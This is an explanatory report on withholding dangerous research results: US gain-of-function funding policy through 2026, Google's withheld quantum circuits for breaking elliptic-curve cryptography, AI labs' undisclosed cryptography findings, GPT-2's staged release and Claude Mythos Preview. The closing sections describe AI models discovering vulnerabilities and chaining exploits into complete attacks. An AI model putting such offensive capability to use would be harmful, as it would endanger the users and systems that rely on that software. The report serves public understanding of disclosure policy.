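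In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers gave their views on the new policy at a workshop in Reno, Nevada. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, report that the participants supported its aims but found it wordy, vague and short of definitions. They did not know what inspections would involve or what a plan to reduce risk should contain, and they expected a lot of extra administration without funding for it. One said that people in their position "literally don't know how to apply this". Others expected institutions to interpret the same rule differently.

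The organisers had invited the participants, who also had an interest in simpler rules. Because the policy was not yet in force, the workshop recorded only the problems people expected. However, GAO, the government's own auditor, had found the same kind of vagueness in the 2017 framework. Gillum and colleagues also cite earlier research in which senior, high-status scientists often resisted safety requirements, which is a particular problem when the lead scientist has to report the project.

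Much less is known about how institutions' committees decided cases under the 2014 policy. GAO examined four HHS agencies, including their internal committees, and found that their procedures were generally consistent with federal guidance on assessing risk. GAO relied on documents and interviews with officials, so its audit can show that the agencies had reasonable procedures but not that the committees reached the right decisions. NIH told the auditors that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects involving the listed agents each year from December 2017 to June 2024. It did not publish how many were DURC. FDA officials said their agency had never refused a pathogen project because of the risks of the research.

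The reviewers' task was also harder than the criteria suggest, because experts disagree about the benefits that reviewers were supposed to weigh, and a university committee of five could hardly be expected to settle the matter. Of eight specialists GAO interviewed, seven thought that gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens had advanced scientific knowledge, but only four thought it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. Seven could name no outbreak or illness that had definitely resulted from such research, while one was convinced that it had caused the Covid-19 pandemic.

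### Executive Order 14292

On 5 May 2025, the day before the new policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In the meantime, agencies were to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries the government considered a concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. They were also to suspend funding for such research in the United States. The order defined this research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and that could have significant consequences for society. It also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had only partly covered.

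Two days later NIH announced that it would stop accepting new applications for such research and told scientists to check their current projects for it. By 9 May no other agency had told institutions what to do, according to the Congressional Research Service. Universities had spent a year preparing for requirements that no longer applied, and now had to work out which projects the order covered. NIH suspended funding for the affected projects in June. OSTP missed its early September 2025 deadline for a new policy, and the government issued the replacement in 2026.

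## The 2026 United States ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research

The government published the replacement policy, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July. Under the earlier policies, officials could approve almost any experiment if they thought the benefits and precautions were good enough. Now the U.S. government refuses to fund one class of experiments, at home or abroad, and sends doubtful cases to a single national review board.

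### Seven outcomes and any pathogen

The ban covers work on a biological agent if scientists aim for one of seven outcomes, produce one, or run "a substantial risk" of producing one. The outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy and include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or more resistant to treatment. Under a footnote, creating mirror organisms, the subject of the scientists' 2024 warning, counts as making an agent more harmful. The ban applies only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences".

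The government's main change from the 2012 policy was to drop the list of 15 agents that went with the seven effects. A biological agent is now any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food, water or materials, or damage natural resources, which, read literally, includes bread mould. The government also dropped the 2012 exception for work that weakens a vaccine's protection for a clinical or agricultural reason.

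Because the definition of an agent is so broad, the test of societal consequences has to be the main limit on what the policy covers. The policy defines these consequences as an event with "a substantially negative outcome" for public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. This wording adds little, but the policy also gives more useful examples, including a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system working properly and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The definition also counts an information hazard as a possible consequence, so a project could lose its funding because of what others might learn from it, even if nothing could escape from the laboratory.

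The rules on foreign research still depend on lists. Federal agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or by a listed institution or person outside the United States, even if the subject is harmless. For other foreign research that could reasonably threaten health or security, the agency must judge whether local oversight is good enough.

### The line between prohibited and potential research

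The policy has a separate category for "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could produce one of the seven outcomes and have the same serious consequences. The government may fund this work if the review board first finds that it does not meet the definition of prohibited research.

The difference is mainly one of probability. An experiment has "the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. The policy does not define the "substantial risk" at which the ban begins. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026), a legal analysis for institutions, calls the distinction critical and lists it among the questions agencies still have to answer.

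The H5N1 work is easy to classify. Both teams were seeking a listed outcome, changes that would help bird flu spread between mammals, so their odds of success would not matter. Antibiotic testing is harder to classify. A laboratory may need to find out how readily bacteria become resistant to a new drug, and experts may well expect some resistance to appear. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and a footnote adds that reviewers should weigh a study's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. But the policy gives no guidance on how much benefit would be enough.

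Adding safety measures does not make a prohibited project permissible. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, explains that the required risk mitigation plan must change the experiment so that no prohibited research takes place. The policy's own definition is stricter. It also excludes plans for carrying out potential research, even though the policy elsewhere allows such research after review. The drafters probably expect scientists to redesign a doubtful experiment until it clearly falls outside the ban.

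### A proposal's path to funding

Before applying for a federal life sciences grant, a university scientist must decide whether the project is prohibited, potential or neither, and attest to the answer in writing. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

If the project might qualify as prohibited or potential, the scientist and the university's review body make an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. This body needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If a funding agency is interested in a potential case, the scientist and the review body write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The reviewers therefore help write the document they are supposed to check. The policy encourages but does not require universities to include local residents on the review body, whereas the NIH Guidelines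 on recombinant DNA require two outside members on each local committee.

The funding agency also checks for cases the university missed, and sends research that may be dangerous gain-of-function work to the national board. The board should reply within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 if the work is urgent for an emergency or national security. Its members are to include specialists in molecular biology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement. The government must name them, which it never did for the reviewers under the 2017 framework. The board must also report publicly each year on its recommendations. The funding agency still makes the final decision.

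If the agency funds the project, the university's review body checks it at least once a year. A scientist who finds that the work may have become prohibited research must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. The Australian mousepox team was trying to control mouse pests and could have attested in good faith that its proposal raised no concern, but it might later have had to stop and report the work.

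Each year the new board may randomly audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations, in which scientists declare that their work is not covered. These audits address a serious weakness of the 2017 framework, under which reviewers saw only the proposals that NIH chose to send them. But the new policy sets no minimum number of audits, and auditing even a few per cent of attestations could mean a lot of reading, because scientists must file one with every life sciences proposal.

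A scientist who deliberately files a negative attestation that is false can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years. Failing to recognise and report prohibited research that arises unexpectedly can bring the same penalties. Agencies must also write compliance into the payment terms of their awards. Baer warns that this could expose institutions to claims under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money from people who obtained it by false statements. Scientists therefore have strong reasons to report or drop a doubtful project rather than argue that it is harmless.

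### Conditions on publication

The policy gives the government no power over journals. Under it, publishers "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential gain-of-function research, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. Since journals have hardly ever rejected a paper on security grounds, these suggestions will probably change little by themselves.

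Authors have firmer duties because they depend on the grant. A risk mitigation plan can require them to tell a publisher about the research before they submit a manuscript, or to limit how they share information. Once the agency funds the project, following the plan becomes a condition of the grant. If a journal advises authors to identify covered research in their cover letters, the authors must also describe their precautions, any conditions on sharing information and the status of the university's review. Editors would then hear about a sensitive paper from its authors instead of spotting the problem themselves. That would be an improvement on 2011, when even NIH did not recognise the problem with the H5N1 studies until the manuscripts arrived.

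In its published explanation, the U.S. government says it does not intend to impede researchers' ability to publish. A duty to warn an editor hardly impedes publication, but a condition that kept unclassified results out of a paper would be hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on open research, unless a statute provided for it. The policy does not mention the directive.

Such a condition could also revive a problem from the H5N1 dispute, because research funded on condition of security review loses its exemption from export controls. The new policy leaves those controls in place and doesn't set up a system for giving redacted details to approved laboratories. An agency that wanted to withhold part of a result would therefore face much the same obstacles as in 2012.

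### An AI-assisted design project

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity is involved. The ban and the board's review can apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent, including one designed on a computer.

Suppose a university team wants to train an AI model to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. At first the team plans to work only on computers. The project still counts as life sciences research, so the lead scientist has to file an attestation, but the ban does not apply to the designs the model produces.

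The team then applies for a second grant to build the most promising phages and test them on bacteria. The policy can cover the project once this plan is written, before any experiment begins. A phage is a biological agent under the policy because it harms bacteria, which are living things. If the team wants each phage to attack more kinds of bacteria, it is also seeking a change in host range, one of the seven outcomes. The project falls outside the ban only because a phage that kills harmful bacteria is unlikely to cause serious harm to society. The lead scientist could therefore reasonably file a negative attestation. If the model had instead redesigned a livestock virus to infect new species, moving from design to construction could make the project ineligible for funding.

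If a university on the government's list joined the project, the agency could not fund even the computer work. If a private company with no federal funding built the phages, the ban would not apply to the construction, and the company would only be "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight.

The exemption protects a large amount of useful software research that cannot infect anyone. Its weakness is that a design for a dangerous organism is an information hazard, which the policy recognises as a possible harm to society. A team could publish such a design without planning to build the organism, and a laboratory outside the policy could then build it. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, but the policy does not give this group power to review a project.

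Companies that make synthetic DNA are another point of control, because most people who want to build a designed organism need to buy DNA or a machine that makes it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of a June 2026 open letter asking lawmakers to require screening of online DNA orders. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, reports that NIH issued guidance on 13 November for a separate national screening policy. By 13 July 2027, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow the policy. This requirement also depends on federal funding, so it would not bind the private company in the example.

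### Support and criticism

In an HHS press release, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that the government has a duty not to fund research that could put Americans at risk, and that the policy replaces "weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards". Reason (2025) notes that critics had long complained that earlier policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments.

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the change a "paradigm shift" and the first explicit prohibition of its kind (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). In a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Nextgov, he gave three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must answer for their reporting. He also argued that funding agencies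 would no longer be able to judge their own work. The new board could bring that about if it uses its power to audit. Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what specific gap another committee would fill. The government's auditors had already identified one gap in 2023, which was that some proposals might never reach HHS.

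The claim that the policy is clear is harder to defend. Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has long wanted tighter controls on this research, but he thought the policy could be applied in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him from a *Science* news article by Sara Reardon. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that the policy seemed intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also objected that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. This is a strong argument against penalising a scientist who fails to recognise an unexpected danger.

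The best evidence for a chilling effect comes from projects that NIH had already paused under the 2025 executive order. There were 40, about half involving tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so experts do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous new outbreak. The outcome covering drug resistance may explain why officials selected so many of these projects. Officials also paused some antibody studies that did not use pathogens directly. The pauses came before the new policy, so they are not evidence of how the board will decide, but they show how widely officials can apply a definition of this kind when no list of agents limits it.

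Other critics thought the government had chosen the wrong remedy. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help to detect, prevent and treat disease. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, told Infection Control Today that ending the funding completely would weaken the main defence against new diseases. Vangie Dennis, a consultant on surgical care, was more favourable, and described the policy as an effort to reduce risks while still supporting science. Segal's proposal addresses only part of the government's concern, because better laboratories would reduce accidents but would not stop someone from misusing a published result.

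Private funding remains the largest gap in the policy. According to a footnote, Congress would have to pass a law to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States. A group of agencies is to consider what else the government could do. Meanwhile, universities with federal life sciences funding must look for covered projects that others pay for and report them to their main federal funder once a year.

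For some privately funded projects, the 2026 policy is weaker than the 2014 one. Under the earlier policy, the veterinary school that took a poultry company's money to study vaccine escape in bird flu was not supposed to proceed with research of concern until a federal agency had approved its plan. The 2026 policy instead requires the school to have its own procedures for identifying and addressing such work, and to report it, but does not require federal approval before the project begins. The same experiment could therefore be ineligible for a federal grant but go ahead with private money.

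### What had taken effect by December 2026

Counted from 20 July, the deadlines were 18 October for setting up the review board and 17 November for issuing agency guidance and establishing the lists of foreign entities. Counting from publication on 28 July would make them only eight days later. As of early December, the government does not appear to have announced the board's members or published the lists. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy as a future change and advised institutions to keep watching for agency guidance.

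One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180 days, which would end on 16 January 2027. NIH used the shorter period in its own notice, so it was late by that measure.

The delay has made the restrictions broader than the policy intends. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end once agencies have issued guidance and the review mechanisms exist. Until then, research that the board might have approved remains paused along with research that the policy would prohibit. Some scientists had been waiting since June 2025.

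Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review bodies, appoint the responsible official and begin annual training. Some do not know whether the first two requirements apply to them. CITI Program points out that one passage applies these only to institutions that propose or support potential gain-of-function research, while another applies them to every institution with federal life sciences funding.

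## Google's withheld quantum circuits for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography

In March 2026, Google withheld part of a computer science result, although no funding rule like the one for biology required it to. Its researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. They published the resources the attack would need but not the circuit design. About two months later, a researcher in France published a similar design.

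### What elliptic curves protect

Elliptic-curve cryptography is a kind of public-key cryptography, like RSA. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. A user picks a secret number $k$, adds a fixed point $P$ to itself $k$ times, and publishes the result:

$$Q = kP$$

A computer can calculate $Q$ quickly even when $k$ is 256 bits long, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover $k$ from $Q$.

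Elliptic-curve cryptography is used in secure web connections, encrypted messaging, software updates and electronic passports, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), the paper that announced Google's result. Bitcoin and Ethereum, which use a curve called secp256k1 to sign transactions, are especially exposed because a blockchain usually has no way to reverse a fraudulent payment.

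Shor's algorithm, a 1994 method for quantum computers, could recover $k$. Today's machines are too small and make too many errors to run it on real keys (Physics World, *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*). Researchers measure what the algorithm would need in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is a unit of quantum memory built from hundreds of error-prone physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long the algorithm would run.

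Earlier designs kept either the number of logical qubits or the number of gates low, but not both. One needed about 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Another needed about 200 million gates but more than twice as many qubits. Google's team had two designs, one with 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates and the other with 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either, a nearly 20-fold reduction. If the machine did half the work in advance, it could find a key about nine minutes after receiving $Q$. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to replace a payment before it was recorded.

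The attack matters even though nobody can run it yet, because the defence takes years to put in place. Post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve, already exists, but companies and governments have to install it in a vast number of systems. Google aims to finish its own move by 2029. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), American and British authorities have set a goal of early 2031, and the NSA has disclosed that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are dormant and vulnerable, many of them because their owners have lost the keys and cannot move them.

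### A proof without the circuits

Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement, had published similar work before and expected to publish this too. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls "pushback on the wisdom of publishing" but does not name the objectors. The compromise was to publish the estimates with a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits existed. A circuit here is the list of operations a quantum computer would carry out.

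In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) write that Google also "engaged with the U.S. government". They do not describe a formal review like the one the NSA ran for cryptographers' manuscripts in the 1980s, and it is unclear whether officials asked for anything.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that a statement is true without revealing why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives a simple example. Suppose someone runs an agreed program that adds two secret numbers, and the answer is 5. The proof shows that the program ran and produced 5, but a reader can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

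In Google's proof the secret input was a circuit for adding two points on secp256k1, the most expensive step in the attack. The agreed program simulated the circuit on an ordinary computer, checked its answers in 9,024 test cases, and confirmed that the numbers of qubits and gates stayed below stated limits. It generated the test cases from the circuit itself, so Google could not simply choose ones that the circuit got right. If a circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing every test was at most

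$$(1-0.01)^{9024} \approx 2^{-130}$$

which is negligible. A circuit that is right 99 per cent of the time is good enough, because Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors.

The proof covered less than the headline claim. *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, points out that a full attack combines 28 of these additions with other steps that nobody outside Google could check. Methods for estimating the whole from the part are well established, so this gap is fairly small. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits is less certain because it assumes engineers can keep error rates low on a machine far larger than any yet built, an assumption that no proof about a circuit could settle.

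Three days after Google's paper came out, the firm nevertheless advised all its clients to use post-quantum methods in new systems. This is some evidence for Google's approach, since at least one adviser to defenders acted on the estimates without seeing the circuits.

### The false proof

In April the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat Google's on every measure, with slightly fewer qubits, about half as many operations, and no Toffoli gates, although any genuine circuit for this task needs them.

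Trail of Bits had exploited programming errors in Google's checking software to make it accept an invalid circuit and miscount the resources the circuit needed. It had not found a better circuit. The software approved the false proof, and nobody could have told it from a real one by examining it. Google corrected the errors, and Trail of Bits stated that Google's scientific claims were unaffected.

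Until then, however, the published proof had been much weaker evidence than it looked. People who believed it were partly relying on the reputation of Google's team, which the proof was meant to make unnecessary. Trail of Bits argues that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof software. It also says it found the errors only because Google had published its simulator with good instructions.

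### Two months to a reconstruction

On 1 June André Schrottenloher of Inria, the French computer science institute, released his own circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). The paper reports that they use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. He published the full design, and his code is open.

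*ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open search in which AI systems look for better circuits. By 26 July, its best entry used fewer qubits and far fewer gates than either of Google's designs. The table gives the resources needed for one point addition on secp256k1. The figures for Google and Schrottenloher come from *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026).

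| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| *ECDSA.Fail*, best overall score (July) | 1,151 | 1.3 million |

The search ranks circuits by the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates. Its best entry had a product about half as large as that of Google's better circuit.

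Schrottenloher got the main idea from Google. In October 2025 Gidney's team had published a paper on Decoded Quantum Interferometry, a quantum algorithm with a different purpose. Much of the computation in both that algorithm and the attack on elliptic curves is multiplication. A quantum computer cannot simply erase its intermediate results, so multiplying large numbers takes a lot of memory, and the 2025 paper explained how to do it with less. Anyone who applied the same technique to elliptic curves would have most of what Google withheld. Gidney writes that the team knew this when it published the proofs and did not expect them to "survive the year".

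Google would have had to withhold a harmless paper months earlier to protect the circuits, and it might not have seen the connection between them at the time. This problem would be hard to avoid in a field where many algorithms share components.

Schrottenloher was also unusually well prepared, because he had helped develop the earlier design with about 1,100 qubits. But others were close to the answer too. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) published separate work on the same problem within days of Google's announcement, in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*. According to Coinlive, Sreeram Kannan, founder of the blockchain company EigenCloud, claimed that two students using AI agents had reached about 80 per cent of Google's result over a weekend. His claim needs some caution, because he was promoting a public contest on the problem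 at the time.

### Gidney's case against the method

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and gave three reasons why he would not use the method again. One was that announcing a secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thought the publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Another was that knowing a solution exists can be enough for people to find it, because they stop wondering whether the search is hopeless. In Bostrom's typology, these are the attention hazard and the idea hazard. A zero-knowledge proof arguably makes both worse, because it shows rivals exactly what performance is possible.

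His remaining reason is physical danger. Publishing a proof keeps the solution secret but reveals who knows it, and a criminal or a government could force those people to talk. He thought it would be "idiotic" to publish such a proof if quantum computers could already run the attack.

Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." His three reasons do not quite establish that, because they count against announcing that one has a secret and would equally support saying nothing. The case for openness over silence depends on his other point, that defenders need to know what resources an attack would require.

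### Google's reasons for withholding

Babbush and colleagues agree that defenders need to know what resources an attack would require. If people overestimate them, they may put off replacing vulnerable systems until it is too late. But a detailed design could also help an attacker, so the team adapted a practice from computer security. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately and publishes the details after the manufacturer has had time to fix it. The delay is usually a few months, and often longer when a flaw is hard to fix.

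The team also had another reason to include a proof, which was that a cryptocurrency's price depends on public confidence, so an alarming, unsupported estimate could do damage even if it was wrong. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to adopt the same approach.

The comparison with software flaws is imperfect because an ordinary embargo ends when the repair is ready. Google gave no date for releasing the circuits, and no update can protect bitcoins whose owners have lost their keys. A bigger difficulty is that nobody had a machine that could run the circuits in the spring of 2026, so secrecy would have protected people only if it had lasted until someone built one. Two months was far too short for that, and too short to replace much cryptography. Google's policy makes more sense if such a machine might appear very soon, which Gidney thought unlikely but possible.

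People outside Google disagreed about whether to withhold the circuits. Babbush and colleagues note that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had recently argued at different times for complete secrecy and for complete openness. In the thread *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, on a forum about post-quantum standards, one participant saw no need for secrecy because a well-funded attacker could hire people to reproduce the work. Symbolic Software accepted that there was a legitimate argument for withholding the circuits but worried about the precedent. It considered Google's team credible, but thought less reliable groups might later ask the public to trust claims that nobody could fully examine.

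### DeepMind's RSA papers of November 2026

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was more open early that November, when it released two papers that anyone could download. They describe weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, an old version that some equipment still uses. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) describes both papers and mentions no advance warning to governments or manufacturers.

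The first paper, written with cryptographers at Inria and the University of California, San Diego, concerns forged signatures. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that another group had already shown in September that an attacker could forge a signature without finding the key. Two DeepMind agents repeated that test in under four days and cut the computing time from 1,380 core-years to 391. A core-year is the work one processor core does in a year. Most of the reduction came from better code. The attack also needs about four billion responses from the device that holds the key, and DeepMind simulated the device in software instead of using a live system.

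The second paper proposes a way to factor many keys with less computation. After a shared preparatory stage that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, each further key would take about 30 times less than before. This saving has been calculated but not demonstrated, because nobody has yet implemented the method.

Google published an attack that a large data centre could carry out now but withheld one that no machine could run. This is less odd given that owners of old equipment had years of notice and a well-tested replacement. American standards have long forbidden new signatures with 1024-bit keys, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure. The September result was also already public, so there was little left to protect.

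### Withholding without a proof

AI companies have since faced the same choice with their models' findings. In July Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and sent advance copies to the US government and industry. HAWK was still a candidate, so full publication gave its designers useful information at little risk to the public.

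The companies were more secretive about cryptography already in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI disclosing that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they did not name the affected systems. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards.

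Their main argument for testing models this way is that early discovery gives defenders time to act. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedules. Unlike Google in March, they gave no resource estimate and no proof, so outsiders have to rely on people who have been briefed. One of them, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

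Withholding details makes a result harder to reconstruct, but it also lets rumours spread. For weeks before the statement, people had speculated online that an AI company had broken RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining a claim about 2048-bit keys (Tangermann, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, 2026). Twenty-one cryptographers launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group on 29 November to advise on how to disclose such breaks (America 2.0, *Has RSA encryption been broken?*, 2026). Such a group could examine a withheld result and publicly vouch for it, giving outsiders some assurance without telling rivals exactly what to aim for.

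## Companies that held back a model: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

OpenAI held back its AI model GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Both models already worked, whereas the circuits that Google withheld were for a machine nobody has built yet. No law required either company to hold back its model, and in both cases somebody else published something comparable within about seven months. OpenAI mostly used the time to study GPT-2, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations whose software the model could help attackers break into.

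### GPT-2 and staged release

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and could continue an opening sentence with several coherent paragraphs. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the trained model because it was worried about malicious uses, such as fake news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse and spam. It published a much smaller version instead, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right and promised to discuss it again in six months.

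The withheld model had 1.5 billion parameters, and the one OpenAI published in February had 124 million. In May the company adopted what it called a staged release, which means releasing a model in steps and watching for effects between them. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November. Meanwhile, as MIT Technology Review reported, selected research institutions studied the full model in partnership with OpenAI.

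Some other developers followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI noted in its six-month review that Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, had decided not to release its large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of GROVER, a similar model, while they studied how to detect its output.

In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with about $50,000 of computing. The next month Salesforce published a slightly larger language model. OpenAI acknowledged in November that larger models had appeared since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give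 other developers "a test case of a full staged release process".

### What OpenAI learned about misuse

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though its partners had shown that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their own ideologies. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people gave the full model's writing an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

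The lack of misuse is fairly weak evidence that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, since a few months is a short time and machine-written text is hard to recognise. It does not show that withholding the model worked, because anyone who wanted a model of that size could download one from August onwards.

Many researchers had criticised the decision from the start. Some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, since journalists had seen the model working before most academics could examine it. Hugh Zhang argued in the online magazine *The Gradient* that the company should publish the model, because people had learned to distrust doctored photographs once they knew about Photoshop and would learn to distrust machine-written text too. Critics also pointed out that a government or a large company could train its own copy, so the restriction would mainly affect academics with small budgets.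 They were largely right, although two graduates also found enough computing power to train a copy.

OpenAI's best defence was that the field needed to practise withholding models before it built a dangerous one. But staged release is a poor method for a dangerous model. Each step is irreversible, because nobody can recall published weights, and how people use a weak model is a poor guide to what they will do with a stronger one. For GPT-3, the successor it announced in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights and sold access through an online service, an early case of structured access. This let the company cut off abusive customers, and it also suited its business. Most leading American developers now release their best models this way.

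### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. According to the organisers, the conference received more than 9,000 submissions, and ethics reviewers examined 13 flagged papers that were otherwise good enough to accept. The organisers rejected four of these on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally. The concerns included privacy and fairness as well as misuse.

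The compulsory statement lasted one year. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced it with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they have discussed negative effects on society. Later versions also cover safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse. The conference kept its ethics reviewers, but neither the checklist nor the ethics review would have applied to GPT-2, because OpenAI published its paper on its own website and not through a conference.

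### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and writing exploits (programs or inputs that take advantage of them). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

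Anthropic was more concerned about the model's ability to exploit software flaws than its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn individual flaws into working exploits and combine them into a complete attack. This ability was one of the company's main reasons for restricting access.

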